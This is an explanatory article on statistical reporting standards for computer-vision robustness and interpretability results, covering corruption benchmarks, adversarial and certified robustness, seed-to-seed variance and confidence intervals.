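# Reporting standards for robustness and interpretability results in computer vision

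## What these evaluations measure and why their numbers vary

A computer vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Nearly all such models today are neural networks. A network has a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts using many example images. Researchers then test the model on images it has not seen. They usually measure accuracy, the share of test images the model labels correctly, on an in-distribution test, whose images come from the same source as the training images.

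People who want to use a vision model will care about its robustness and interpretability, which an in-distribution test does not measure. Robustness concerns whether accuracy holds up when the images change. Interpretability, at least in work on single images, concerns what in the image the answer depended on. Papers on both topics report numbers, and reporting standards are conventions about what else readers need to judge those numbers, such as how many images and trained models were used, and which code and hardware.

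### Robustness tests and attribution maps

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses images that differ systematically from the training images. The test images may be degraded, such as a photograph of a toucan obscured by fog. They may be in a different medium, as when a model that learned school buses from photographs is tested on a pencil drawing of one. Or they may come from a different place, as when a pneumonia detector trained on one hospital's X-rays is tested on X-rays from another hospital, which has different scanners and patients.

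ImageNet-C is a widely used test with corrupted images. To create it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 digital corruptions, including fog, frost, motion blur and pixelation, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 object classes. They applied each corruption at five severities, added up a model's error rates over those severities, and divided the total by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better.

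The choice of measure matters even in this simple set-up. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored better than AlexNet (76.7 against 100), but it also made fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error, to count only the errors that corruption added, ResNet-50's advantage disappeared. The test is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and reports that Gaussian noise (random speckle) visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3 upwards. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 on the grounds that the corruption often hides the object altogether.

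An adversarial test measures a model's performance in the worst case instead of the average case. An attack algorithm searches for a change to each image, within a stated limit, that makes the model answer wrongly. The limit may, for example, allow every colour value of every pixel to move by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A photograph of a tabby cat altered this way still looks the same to a person, but the model may label it a toaster. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under the attack. It depends on the attack as well as the model, since a stronger attack may find changes that a weaker one missed, and new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences. Certified robustness does not depend on the attack, because it is the share of test images for which a program proves that no alteration within the limit changes the predicted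 class.

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the model's output. If a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, it is reassuring to find the highest scores on a cloudy patch in the lung, but finding them on the metal letter that a technician placed in the corner could mean the model has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Accuracy can be checked against labels, but there are no correct maps to compare against, so researchers score maps indirectly with an attribution metric. One common metric deletes the highest-scored pixels and measures how far the model's output drops.

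### Four sources of variation

Each of these tests produces a number that would change somewhat if the researchers repeated the work. Four things can cause this variation.

| Source | What could have been otherwise | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which images the researchers tested (sampling error) | Another draw of photographs from the same source | More test images |
| Which training run produced the model (run-to-run variation) | Initial weights, order of the training images, random cropping and flipping | More trained models |
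| Randomness inside the evaluation | A sampled answer, the random starting point of an attack | Repeating the evaluation and averaging; also more test images |
| Compute environment | Hardware, drivers, libraries, numerical precision, image-loading code | Neither more images nor more models; only recording the environment and testing in others |

The second row needs a qualification. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and models that differ only in their seeds get different scores on the same test set. Part of that spread, however, comes from the test set being finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates the parts. On average over test sets of n images,

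variance between runs = (1 − 1/n) × V_model + (1/n) × V_image

where V_model is the variance, over runs, of the accuracy that each model would have on the whole population of images, and V_image is the run-to-run variance of the result on a single image (right or wrong), averaged over images. A large test set shrinks the second term to almost nothing. The first term stays however many images there are, and only averaging over more trained models brings it down. In Jordan's ImageNet classifiers the part that stays had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on photographs like the training photographs, but 0.257 points on drawings. If that pattern is general, robustness papers need repeated training more than papers about ordinary accuracy do.

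Whether run-to-run variation or sampling error is larger depends on the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a language model on a benchmark of 1,000 items, reports run-to-run variation about twice the sampling error. On ImageNet, by contrast, the run-to-run variation of 0.034 points is well below the sampling error of a 50,000-image test. A paper therefore cannot assume that the ratio from another experiment applies to its own.

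An error bar may also cover variation from the choice of test data but not from training, or the reverse. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, computes its intervals from 10,000 random redraws of the questions. It states that these intervals describe only the particular trained models, not other training runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) instead trains each detector with four seeds and forms its intervals from all 256 ways of redrawing four runs. It warns that they omit the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs. Error bars of the same length in the two papers would therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty. Four runs are also very few. Even if all four favour the same method, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125.

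An ordinary classifier returns its highest-scoring class every time, so there is hardly any randomness within its evaluation. Models that write their answers in words usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so their answers to the same question can vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of such a model's score into the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, and the variance between answers to the same question. Asking each question K times and averaging divides the variance between answers by K but doesn't change the variance between questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more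 than two thirds. Fixing the evaluation's seed makes the score repeatable, which is useful for checking code, but the score is still a single arbitrary draw.

The compute environment can shift every score in the same direction. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues), a review of 107 papers about faulty evaluation, describes a comparison of four common software libraries in which only one shrank an image of a circle without jagged artefacts. As a result, the same image generator got different scores on a standard quality measure depending on the library. A larger test set would measure that shift more precisely but would not remove it. Small rounding differences between chips also affect scores, and during training they can act like a change of seed.

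### The standard error of an accuracy

Sampling error is the one source that a reader can often estimate from the paper alone. If a model labels a share p of n independently drawn images correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 100 images, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. For 75.9% on 50,000 images, it is 0.19 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 72% to 88% for the first result and from 75.5% to 76.3% for the second. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images because n is under a square root.

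In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) checked the formula on three classification tasks by redrawing the data many times, and it matched the spread they observed reasonably well. The formula estimates only how much the score would vary with new images. People sometimes use it to predict how much the score would vary with a new seed on the same images, but in Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it overstated that variance by a factor of about 2.5.

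The formula also assumes that the images are independent, and in robustness work they often are not. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of each of 50,000 photographs, 3.75 million images in all, but a photograph that is hard to classify in fog is likely to be hard in frost too. If a model got all 75 versions of each photograph either right or wrong together, the effective number of images would be 50,000, and a standard error computed from 3.75 million would be almost nine times too small. The same problem arises with several X-rays of one patient. A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding the correlations within each group to the variance. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one.

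A standard error accounts only for random variation. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, had duplicates in the training set. Such duplicates inflate test scores, and confidence intervals do not account for that inflation.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Most papers claim that one model is better than another, so the error that matters is that of the difference. When the models saw different images, the two errors combine as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both models saw the same images, the correct formula is

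SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, image by image. For right-or-wrong scores there is an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Let b be the share of images that only model A gets right, and c the share that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

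If two hypothetical models, A and B, have accuracies of 80% and 77% on the same 1,000 images, the unpaired standard error of the 3-point difference is 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 6. If the stored results show that A alone was right on 6% of the images and B alone on 3%, the paired standard error is 0.94 points, and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 5, which excludes zero. The accuracies are unchanged, but the interval is narrower because the 91% of images on which both models were right or both were wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same images wrong, as they usually do.

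It does not help with noise that the models do not share. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two language models near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level, and a paired one needs 8. If the evaluators also average over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Nor does pairing by image say anything about other training runs of A and B. It also needs the per-image outputs, the stored result for every test image, and a reader who has only the two accuracies from two papers is left with the wider unpaired error. (How many images a planned comparison needs is a separate calculation, of statistical power.)

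### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Authors use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a second result can establish.

Repeating a run means executing the same code with the same data, seed and machine. The results should be identical, and any difference is due to non-determinism. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the size of this effect in their own setup by training 200 times with every seed fixed.

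Reproducing a result means that someone else obtains the published number from the released code and data. Success shows that the number follows from those materials, but any error in the code will recur. Failure can be hard to interpret. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new versions of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, with nearly the original recipe. The original training text was no longer available, so they used a more recent collection, and they also changed some settings. On most tasks, the original model's score fell within the range of the new models' scores, but it beat all 25 on one task and fell short of them all on another. Either chance or the altered recipe could explain these two exceptions.

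Replicating a finding means testing the same claim with new data, new models or independently written code. Jordan replicated an earlier report that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. He multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in training and compared the result with an unmodified run from the same seed. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The effect was much weaker after short training. The replication confirmed the finding and showed that it depends on training length, which rerunning the original code could not have shown.

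### Claims about a model and claims about a method

Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artefact, which is one set of weights, from claims about a procedure, which could produce any number of networks. "This downloadable network keeps 60% accuracy in fog" is a claim about an artefact, while "Training with blurred images makes networks more robust to fog" is about a procedure. The type of claim determines which repetitions are worth running.

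A claim about a single model doesn't require retraining, because the model's weights are fixed. The uncertainty comes from the images, any randomness in the evaluation, and the compute environment. Testing the model on more photographs taken in fog will help, as will repeating the evaluation on a second machine. The same applies to attribution. Evidence that one deployed X-ray model relies on the corner marker has to come from many X-rays passed through that model.

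A claim about a method needs several trained models on each side of the comparison. With one run of each, Bouthillier and colleagues found in simulations based on five tasks, the usual rule of declaring a winner when the gap exceeds a typical published improvement missed about 75% of real improvements and announced a false one in about 10% of cases. More seeds help only up to a point if everything else stays fixed. When k runs share one search for training settings, such as the learning rate, their results are correlated, and the variance of their average is

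V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

with V the variance of a single run and ρ the correlation between runs. The second term does not go to zero as k grows. Varying the data split, the order of the images and the initial weights together lowers ρ at no extra cost per run. Repeating the search itself would remove the problem, but in their experiments 100 runs took 1,070 hours that way and 21 hours with a single search.

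When a method is evaluated, the choice of test images is a source of error alongside variation between trained models. Sellam and colleagues account for both with the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of the trained models and, separately, of the test examples, with replacement, and computes the average score for each combination. The spread of these averages reflects both sources of error. When the method is a modification that can start from an existing model, they recommend applying it to each model and comparing the result with the unmodified version of that model, so that the scores are paired by model.

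Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, points out that the sentence "our method outperforms the state of the art on image classification" refers to populations of tasks, rival methods, and training runs. Running fifty seeds on ImageNet samples only the training runs, so the result still concerns one task.

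## Fifty ImageNet classifiers that differ only in random seed

Changing only the random seed can move a robustness score by several points while ordinary accuracy barely changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with the same code, data and settings but a new seed each time. They also took BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The BiT runs differ in slightly more than the seed because the researchers initialized the new weights in three ways, with ten runs for each.

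Every model then classified the clean ImageNet validation photographs, the same photographs with ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 (the harshest), and ObjectNet, a crowdsourced collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. In the table, SD is the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. The "ceiling" columns, explained below, give the largest SD that a finite test set could produce if all the models were equally good.

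| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | SD | Ceiling | BiT accuracy | SD | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 86.2% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | – | 52.0% | 0.5 | – |

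The seed hardly affects scores on clean photographs but greatly affects them on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, two ResNet-50s picked at random differ by an average of 2.7 points on pixelated photographs. A researcher who trains one network with a new method and one without it should therefore expect a gap of about that size, in either direction, even if the method does nothing.

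### Why the size of the test set cannot explain the spread

Some spread between runs appears even when all the models are equally good. Suppose that a newly trained network gets image i wrong with probability eᵢ, and that its errors on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins. Its accuracy on n images then varies between runs with variance

(1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

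For a given average accuracy p, this variance is largest when all the images are equally hard. It then equals p(1 − p)/n, the square of the usual standard error, so independent errors cannot produce a spread larger than the standard error. For ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, the standard error is √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. The observed spread is about 13 times as large, so independent errors account for less than 1% of the variance. The rest must come from some networks being better than others at pixelated photographs in general.

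On clean photographs ResNet-50's spread is below its ceiling, so there is no need to suppose any real difference between the models.

BiT is right on nearly half of the low-contrast photographs, and its spread there is still more than eight times the ceiling. This largely answers the objection that the experiment uses extreme corruptions and that nobody would deploy a network that recognises one pixelated photograph in five. A better objection is that papers usually report an average over many corruptions, which varies less between seeds than a score on one corruption. If ResNet-50's scores on the four corruptions in the table vary independently, their average has an SD of only about 0.7 points. A claim about pixelation alone therefore needs more seeds than a claim about the average.

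### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues attribute the spread to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test. The training data do not determine which of these models it produces, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed. The models may rely on different cues that lead to the same predictions on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones.

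The paper's simplest example comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that difference. β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally well. Yet the epidemic peaks with 23% of the population infected at once in the first case and 40% in the second. The values a fitting program returns depend on where it starts.

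Underspecification should make retrained models fail by different amounts, whereas a flaw in the training data should make them fail in the same way. As an example of a data flaw, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so retrained models should also rely on ink and fail on unmarked skin.

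The 50 ResNet-50s lost an average of 56 points on pixelated photographs, and individual models varied around that average by a few points depending on the seed. Underspecification, as measured here, therefore explains why the models differ but not why they all do so badly. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their measurement is conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally accurate models. That is reasonable, and a different training procedure might find a much more robust network with the same clean accuracy, but the experiment does not show that such a network exists.

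### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

D'Amour and colleagues found little sign that the classifiers with the best clean accuracy were also the most robust, so a developer who trains several and keeps the one with the best clean score may not get the most robust one. For both networks, the 95% confidence interval for every correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on a corruption included zero. The same was true of correlations between accuracy on one corruption and accuracy on another, so a seed that does well on pixelation need not do well on contrast.

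Fifty models cannot show that a correlation is exactly zero. A measured correlation of zero would have a confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.28, or −0.36 to 0.36 with 30 models. The result also applies only to networks trained with the same recipe. BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row of the table, and D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models trained on more data improved on both clean and shifted images. Clean accuracy can therefore help in choosing between architectures even when it is nearly useless for choosing between seeds.

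The spread on ObjectNet is small, so it required a more sensitive analysis. D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread that would arise if errors fell on the models at random. One way to run such a test is to count how many models got each image wrong, assign those errors to randomly chosen models, and recompute every model's accuracy. Repeating this many times gives the range of spreads to expect if no model is better than another. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a spread at least as large as the observed one.

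On ObjectNet, the p-value was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT. On clean ImageNet photographs, it was 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT, so chance could easily have produced those spreads. The researchers treat the p-values as descriptive statistics rather than formal tests, but the values agree with the arithmetic for ImageNet-C.

The same team fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation. The networks' scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and noise from a finite test set would by itself be about 3.6 times larger on the smaller one. The test shows that the two spreads differ, but does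 not rule out this noise as the cause. Comparing two of the networks is more informative. Their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but on the new camera one network's matched markedly better than the other's.

### Ten thousand seeds on ordinary test images

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how the random seed affects accuracy on in-distribution tests. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. He also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet 50 times each, and the best and worst runs of each network differed by 0.37 to 0.46 percentage points. He notes that reviewers often consider gains of this size worth publishing. He suspects that the field selects lucky seeds unintentionally, because researchers change their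 models many times and keep what works, and reviewers favour the highest scores among more than 10,000 submissions a year.

The range between the best and worst seeds exaggerates the problem, however, because it grows with the number of runs. In 10,000 draws from a bell curve, the expected range is 7.7 standard deviations. Picard's standard deviation was only 0.23 points, which gives an expected range of 1.8 points. He found almost exactly that, so his best and worst seeds are about as extreme as chance would predict. The standard deviation is more useful to report because it does not depend on the number of seeds tried.

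Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argued that variation between seeds matters less in practice than people had thought. If some seeds really produce better models, those models should also do better on new images. To test this, Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After long training, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The single best run on one half was no better than average on the other.

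Errors on different images were almost independent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both images correctly, and 21.83% did.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the variance between runs subtracts the noise and leaves V_model, the variance in true accuracy:

V_model = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance between runs − V_image/n)

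The measured accuracies of 1,000 ResNet-18s on clean ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, compared with the 0.034 already given for true accuracy, so about 92% of the variance was noise from the finite test set. The spread in Picard's scan probably has a similar explanation. His longer CIFAR-10 runs averaged 90.7% accuracy, for which the standard-error formula gives 0.29 points. The formula overstates the variance on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5, and correcting for this gives 0.18 points, close to the 0.20 that Picard observed.

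Jordan's conclusion holds for networks trained to convergence by a stable recipe. When he stopped the CIFAR-10 training after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Training can also be unstable when it starts from a pretrained network. When he fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT on a small dataset, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

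### The same analysis on shifted images

Distribution shift is the other exception. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on several other collections and removed the finite-test-set noise in the same way. The true standard deviation was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, whose makers tried to match the original photographs. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The 0.257 already given for drawings was measured on ImageNet-Sketch.

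Jordan's results therefore support D'Amour and colleagues' finding that seeds matter little on ordinary test images and more on shifted ones. The ObjectNet figures are about 0.2 points in both studies. Jordan's results also suggest that the 2.4 points on pixelated photographs are not typical, and that the effect of the seed depends heavily on the kind of shift.

His larger sample also helps show whether clean accuracy correlates with robustness. Most of the variation in clean scores is noise, so even if true clean accuracy determined robustness completely, the measured correlation would be only about 0.034/0.118 = 0.29, provided the noise is independent of the shifted score. The weak correlations among the 50 ResNet-50s might therefore be due to noise in the clean scores rather than to the networks themselves. But with 1,000 networks, clean accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance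 on each shifted collection. Correcting for the noise in the clean scores raises this to 12% at most, so the true relationship is also weak. The only notable correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (14% of the variance), both of which contain many drawings.

Jordan does not claim to know why shift has this effect, but he points to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression, a much simpler model. If the training images never vary in some respect, the weights that respond to it stay near their random starting values. New images that do vary in that respect then expose the differences between runs. Starting from pretrained weights should reduce the problem, since the starting point is no longer random. The BiT results only partly fit this explanation, since BiT's spread was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated photographs but larger on low-contrast ones and on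 ObjectNet. The two networks also differ in size and accuracy, which confounds the comparison.

### What three seeds can show

Most researchers can't train a model fifty times, so they often train it three times instead. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, show how little three runs can establish. They start from a pretrained classifier that processes a small version of the whole image and then four regions in turn. One of their additions blurs the edges of a region when the classifier zooms out. They trained versions with and without blurring on three seeds each and tested them on a fixed set of 3,000 ImageNet-R images. Average accuracy was 85.267% with blurring and 85.167% without it.

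The difference of 0.100 points amounts to three images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.622 to 0.822, so the data are compatible with blurring helping by 0.8 points or hurting by 0.6. The interval comes from the formula

mean difference ± t × s/√k

where k is the number of seeds and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions, paired by seed. Working back from the published interval, s is about 0.29 points.

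The multiplier t is 1.96 for a large number of seeds but 4.30 for three. The larger multiplier compensates for the error in s, which is itself an estimate and is unreliable when calculated from only three differences. Three differences provide only two degrees of freedom, because calculating the mean uses one up. If the differences follow a bell curve, s is less than half the true value 22% of the time, and an interval based on it would be far too short. With a multiplier of 1.96, a "95%" interval would cover the true difference only 81% of the time.

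More seeds help in two ways, since t falls and √k rises. If s stayed at 0.29, the interval would shrink as follows.

| Seeds per version | Multiplier t | Interval extends to each side by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.72 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.36 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.21 points |
| 35 | 2.03 | 0.10 points |

A measured difference of 0.100 points would thus need about 35 seeds to reach the edge of significance. This estimate is uncertain because s is so poorly known. Another comparison in the same study, between the version without blurring and a version that can stop early, has an interval from −1.786 to 1.719, which implies an s of 0.71.

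Three seeds are still much better than one. In Li and colleagues' main table, which uses a single run per version, the version without blurring leads on ImageNet-R by 0.767 points, but the order reversed over three seeds. The single runs also used three graphics processors instead of one, and hardware can change results even with a fixed seed. Li and colleagues rightly say that their three-seed study does not establish equal performance. But they write elsewhere in the paper that the version without blurring does better on ImageNet-R, which the repeated runs do not support.

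Work on vision-language models such as CLIP raises the same problem. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Text as Partial Constraint*, report that their training method raises CLIP's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 0% to 64.05%, a gain too large for seed variation to plausibly explain. But they also remove parts of the method one at a time, and one removal lowers clean accuracy by only 0.26 points. Their main tables give single numbers without a spread. A figure about the method's settings shows variation over three seeds, but readers still can't tell whether the 0.26-point drop is more than chance.

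### Why reporting the best seed is tuning on the test set

A researcher who trains ten networks and reports the best one adds about 1.5 standard deviations to the average score. This amounts to tuning the seed on the test images. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, the average network scored 94.42% and some seeds exceeded 95%, which looks like a 10% cut in errors. By splitting the test set, he showed that almost none of that advantage carries over to new images from the same distribution.

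Choosing the best seed can give a real advantage on shifted images. The best of 50 ResNet-50s should score about 5 points above the average on pixelated photographs, and most of that advantage should persist on new photographs with the same corruption. A developer who needs one good network may reasonably choose it this way, provided that the reported score comes from images not used to make the choice. The chosen network will probably not have an advantage on other corruptions, because scores on different corruptions are only weakly correlated. Its score is also not evidence for the training method, because anyone who repeats the training with a new seed should expect the average score.

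The choice of when to stop training raises the same issue. For each model in their main table, Li and colleagues chose the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest accuracy on the same images they used to report results. On ImageNet-R, the version without blurring scored 85.900% at its best epoch and 84.867% at the last. Some of that gap may be a real decline from training too long, but measuring how much would require a separate set of images for choosing the epoch.

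## Ten small networks and their certified robustness

The random seed also affects how much of a network's robustness a program can prove. In an experiment published in 2026, two researchers trained ten small ResNets on each of two sets of images, changing only the seed. The sets were MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and orbital photographs of Mars, in which the networks had to detect frost. They stopped training each network once it reached a chosen accuracy, then ran a verification program on 100 test images per network. On MNIST, accuracy varied by 0.057 percentage points between seeds, but certified robustness had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. On Mars frost, the largest standard deviation in certified robustness was 11.8 points.

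The same researchers surveyed 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness, and found that none gave a confidence interval. The two largest gains were 9.85 and 8.5 points. They concluded that gains in this field are probably no larger than the variation between seeds, and so are unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, mainly because the surveyed methods train networks differently from the ten in the experiment.

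### What a verifier proves

A verifier receives a network, an image with its correct label, and a limit ε on how much each pixel's value may change. It tries to prove that the network gives the correct label to every image within that limit. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges of values.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with a network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLU the range is 0 to 2, so the output also lies between 0 and 2. In a classifier, the verifier computes bounds in the same way for the correct class's score minus each rival's score. If every lower bound is positive, it has proved the image robust.

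This technique is interval bound propagation (IBP). Its ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both hold the value x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1 IBP gives a range of −2 to 2, because it treats the two neurons as independent. A proof can therefore fail even though the network is robust. A complete verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases, for example one where a ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. The ranges are narrower within each case, and the verifier splits again wherever they are still too wide. With unlimited time it would reach an answer for every image, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set a time limit.

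The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a scoring system that awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, awards none for a time-out, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Certified robustness, by contrast, counts only the proofs, so a time-out lowers it as much as a counterexample does. Certified robustness is therefore a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is robust.

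The bound can be very loose. Mao and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images altered by an attack, and it classified 98.97% of test images correctly under a strong attack with ε = 0.1. They list its certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That figure is uncertain, since a verifier that could prove robustness for a quarter of all images would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time.

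The score also depends on the verifier. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) certified one MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with several incomplete methods. IBP certified 86.8% of images, DeepZ 46.7% and CROWN 12.4%, although DeepZ and CROWN usually give narrower ranges than IBP. The researchers had trained this network with IBP, which made it particularly easy for IBP to verify. When two seeds differ in certified robustness, the network with the higher score may be more robust or only easier to verify.

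### How much of the spread is noise

The comparison with sampling noise used for the ImageNet classifiers also applies here. With 100 images, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value were 5 points and the scores were normally distributed, the measured value would fall between 2.7 and 7.3 points in 95% of experiments.

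The 28.9 points on MNIST are far outside that range. The 11.8 points on Mars frost are too, even allowing for this being the largest value across several perturbation sizes. But noise alone could easily produce several of the other Mars frost values, which were between 4.9 and 6.3 points.

The researchers also compared the spread with published gains, where picking the largest value matters more. They used a chi-square test to check whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in their survey. For Mars frost they got p = 0.0456, which is weak evidence for a value chosen because it was the largest. The 11.8 points also include up to 5 points of sampling noise, and removing all 5 leaves √(11.8² − 5²) = 10.7. Against the largest gain, 9.85 points, the test gave p = 0.171. The MNIST spread passed both tests easily.

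As expected, the spread depends on the perturbation size. The verifier can prove nearly every image robust for every network when ε is tiny and almost none when ε is large, so seeds can differ greatly only in between, where certified robustness falls steeply. Suppose it falls steadily from 90% to 10% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.010. Two networks whose curves are shifted by 0.001 in ε would then differ by 20 percentage points at ε = 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that shift is only about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A large difference in certified robustness at one ε can therefore reflect a very small difference in the perturbation a network tolerates.

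The contrast with accuracy also comes partly from the design. Stopping every network at the same accuracy makes their accuracies similar, and some networks may have trained longer than others. Jordan found that seeds matter more when training stops early, so the same recipe run to convergence might give a smaller spread.

The researchers also checked whether networks that did well on one set of test images did well on another. On MNIST the correlations were between 0.966 and 0.989, so the differences between those networks are real. On Mars frost they ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on the perturbation size. The researchers warn that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new images.

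Sampling noise may explain most of this. If each set contains 100 images and noise contributes 5 points, the expected correlation is

1 − 5²/(observed standard deviation)²

That gives 0.97 for a spread of 28.9 points, 0.82 for 11.8 and 0.37 for 6.3, which is close to the range of correlations the researchers found. Larger test sets should therefore raise the weak correlations. Ten networks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

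### Networks trained for certification

The ten networks had ordinary training, but methods for raising certified robustness often use certified training, which calculates the verifier's ranges during training and penalises the network when those ranges allow a wrong answer. Such networks are much easier to verify, and researchers test them with far larger perturbations. The usual limits on MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3, whereas the correlations in the seed experiment are for limits of 0.006 to 0.008.

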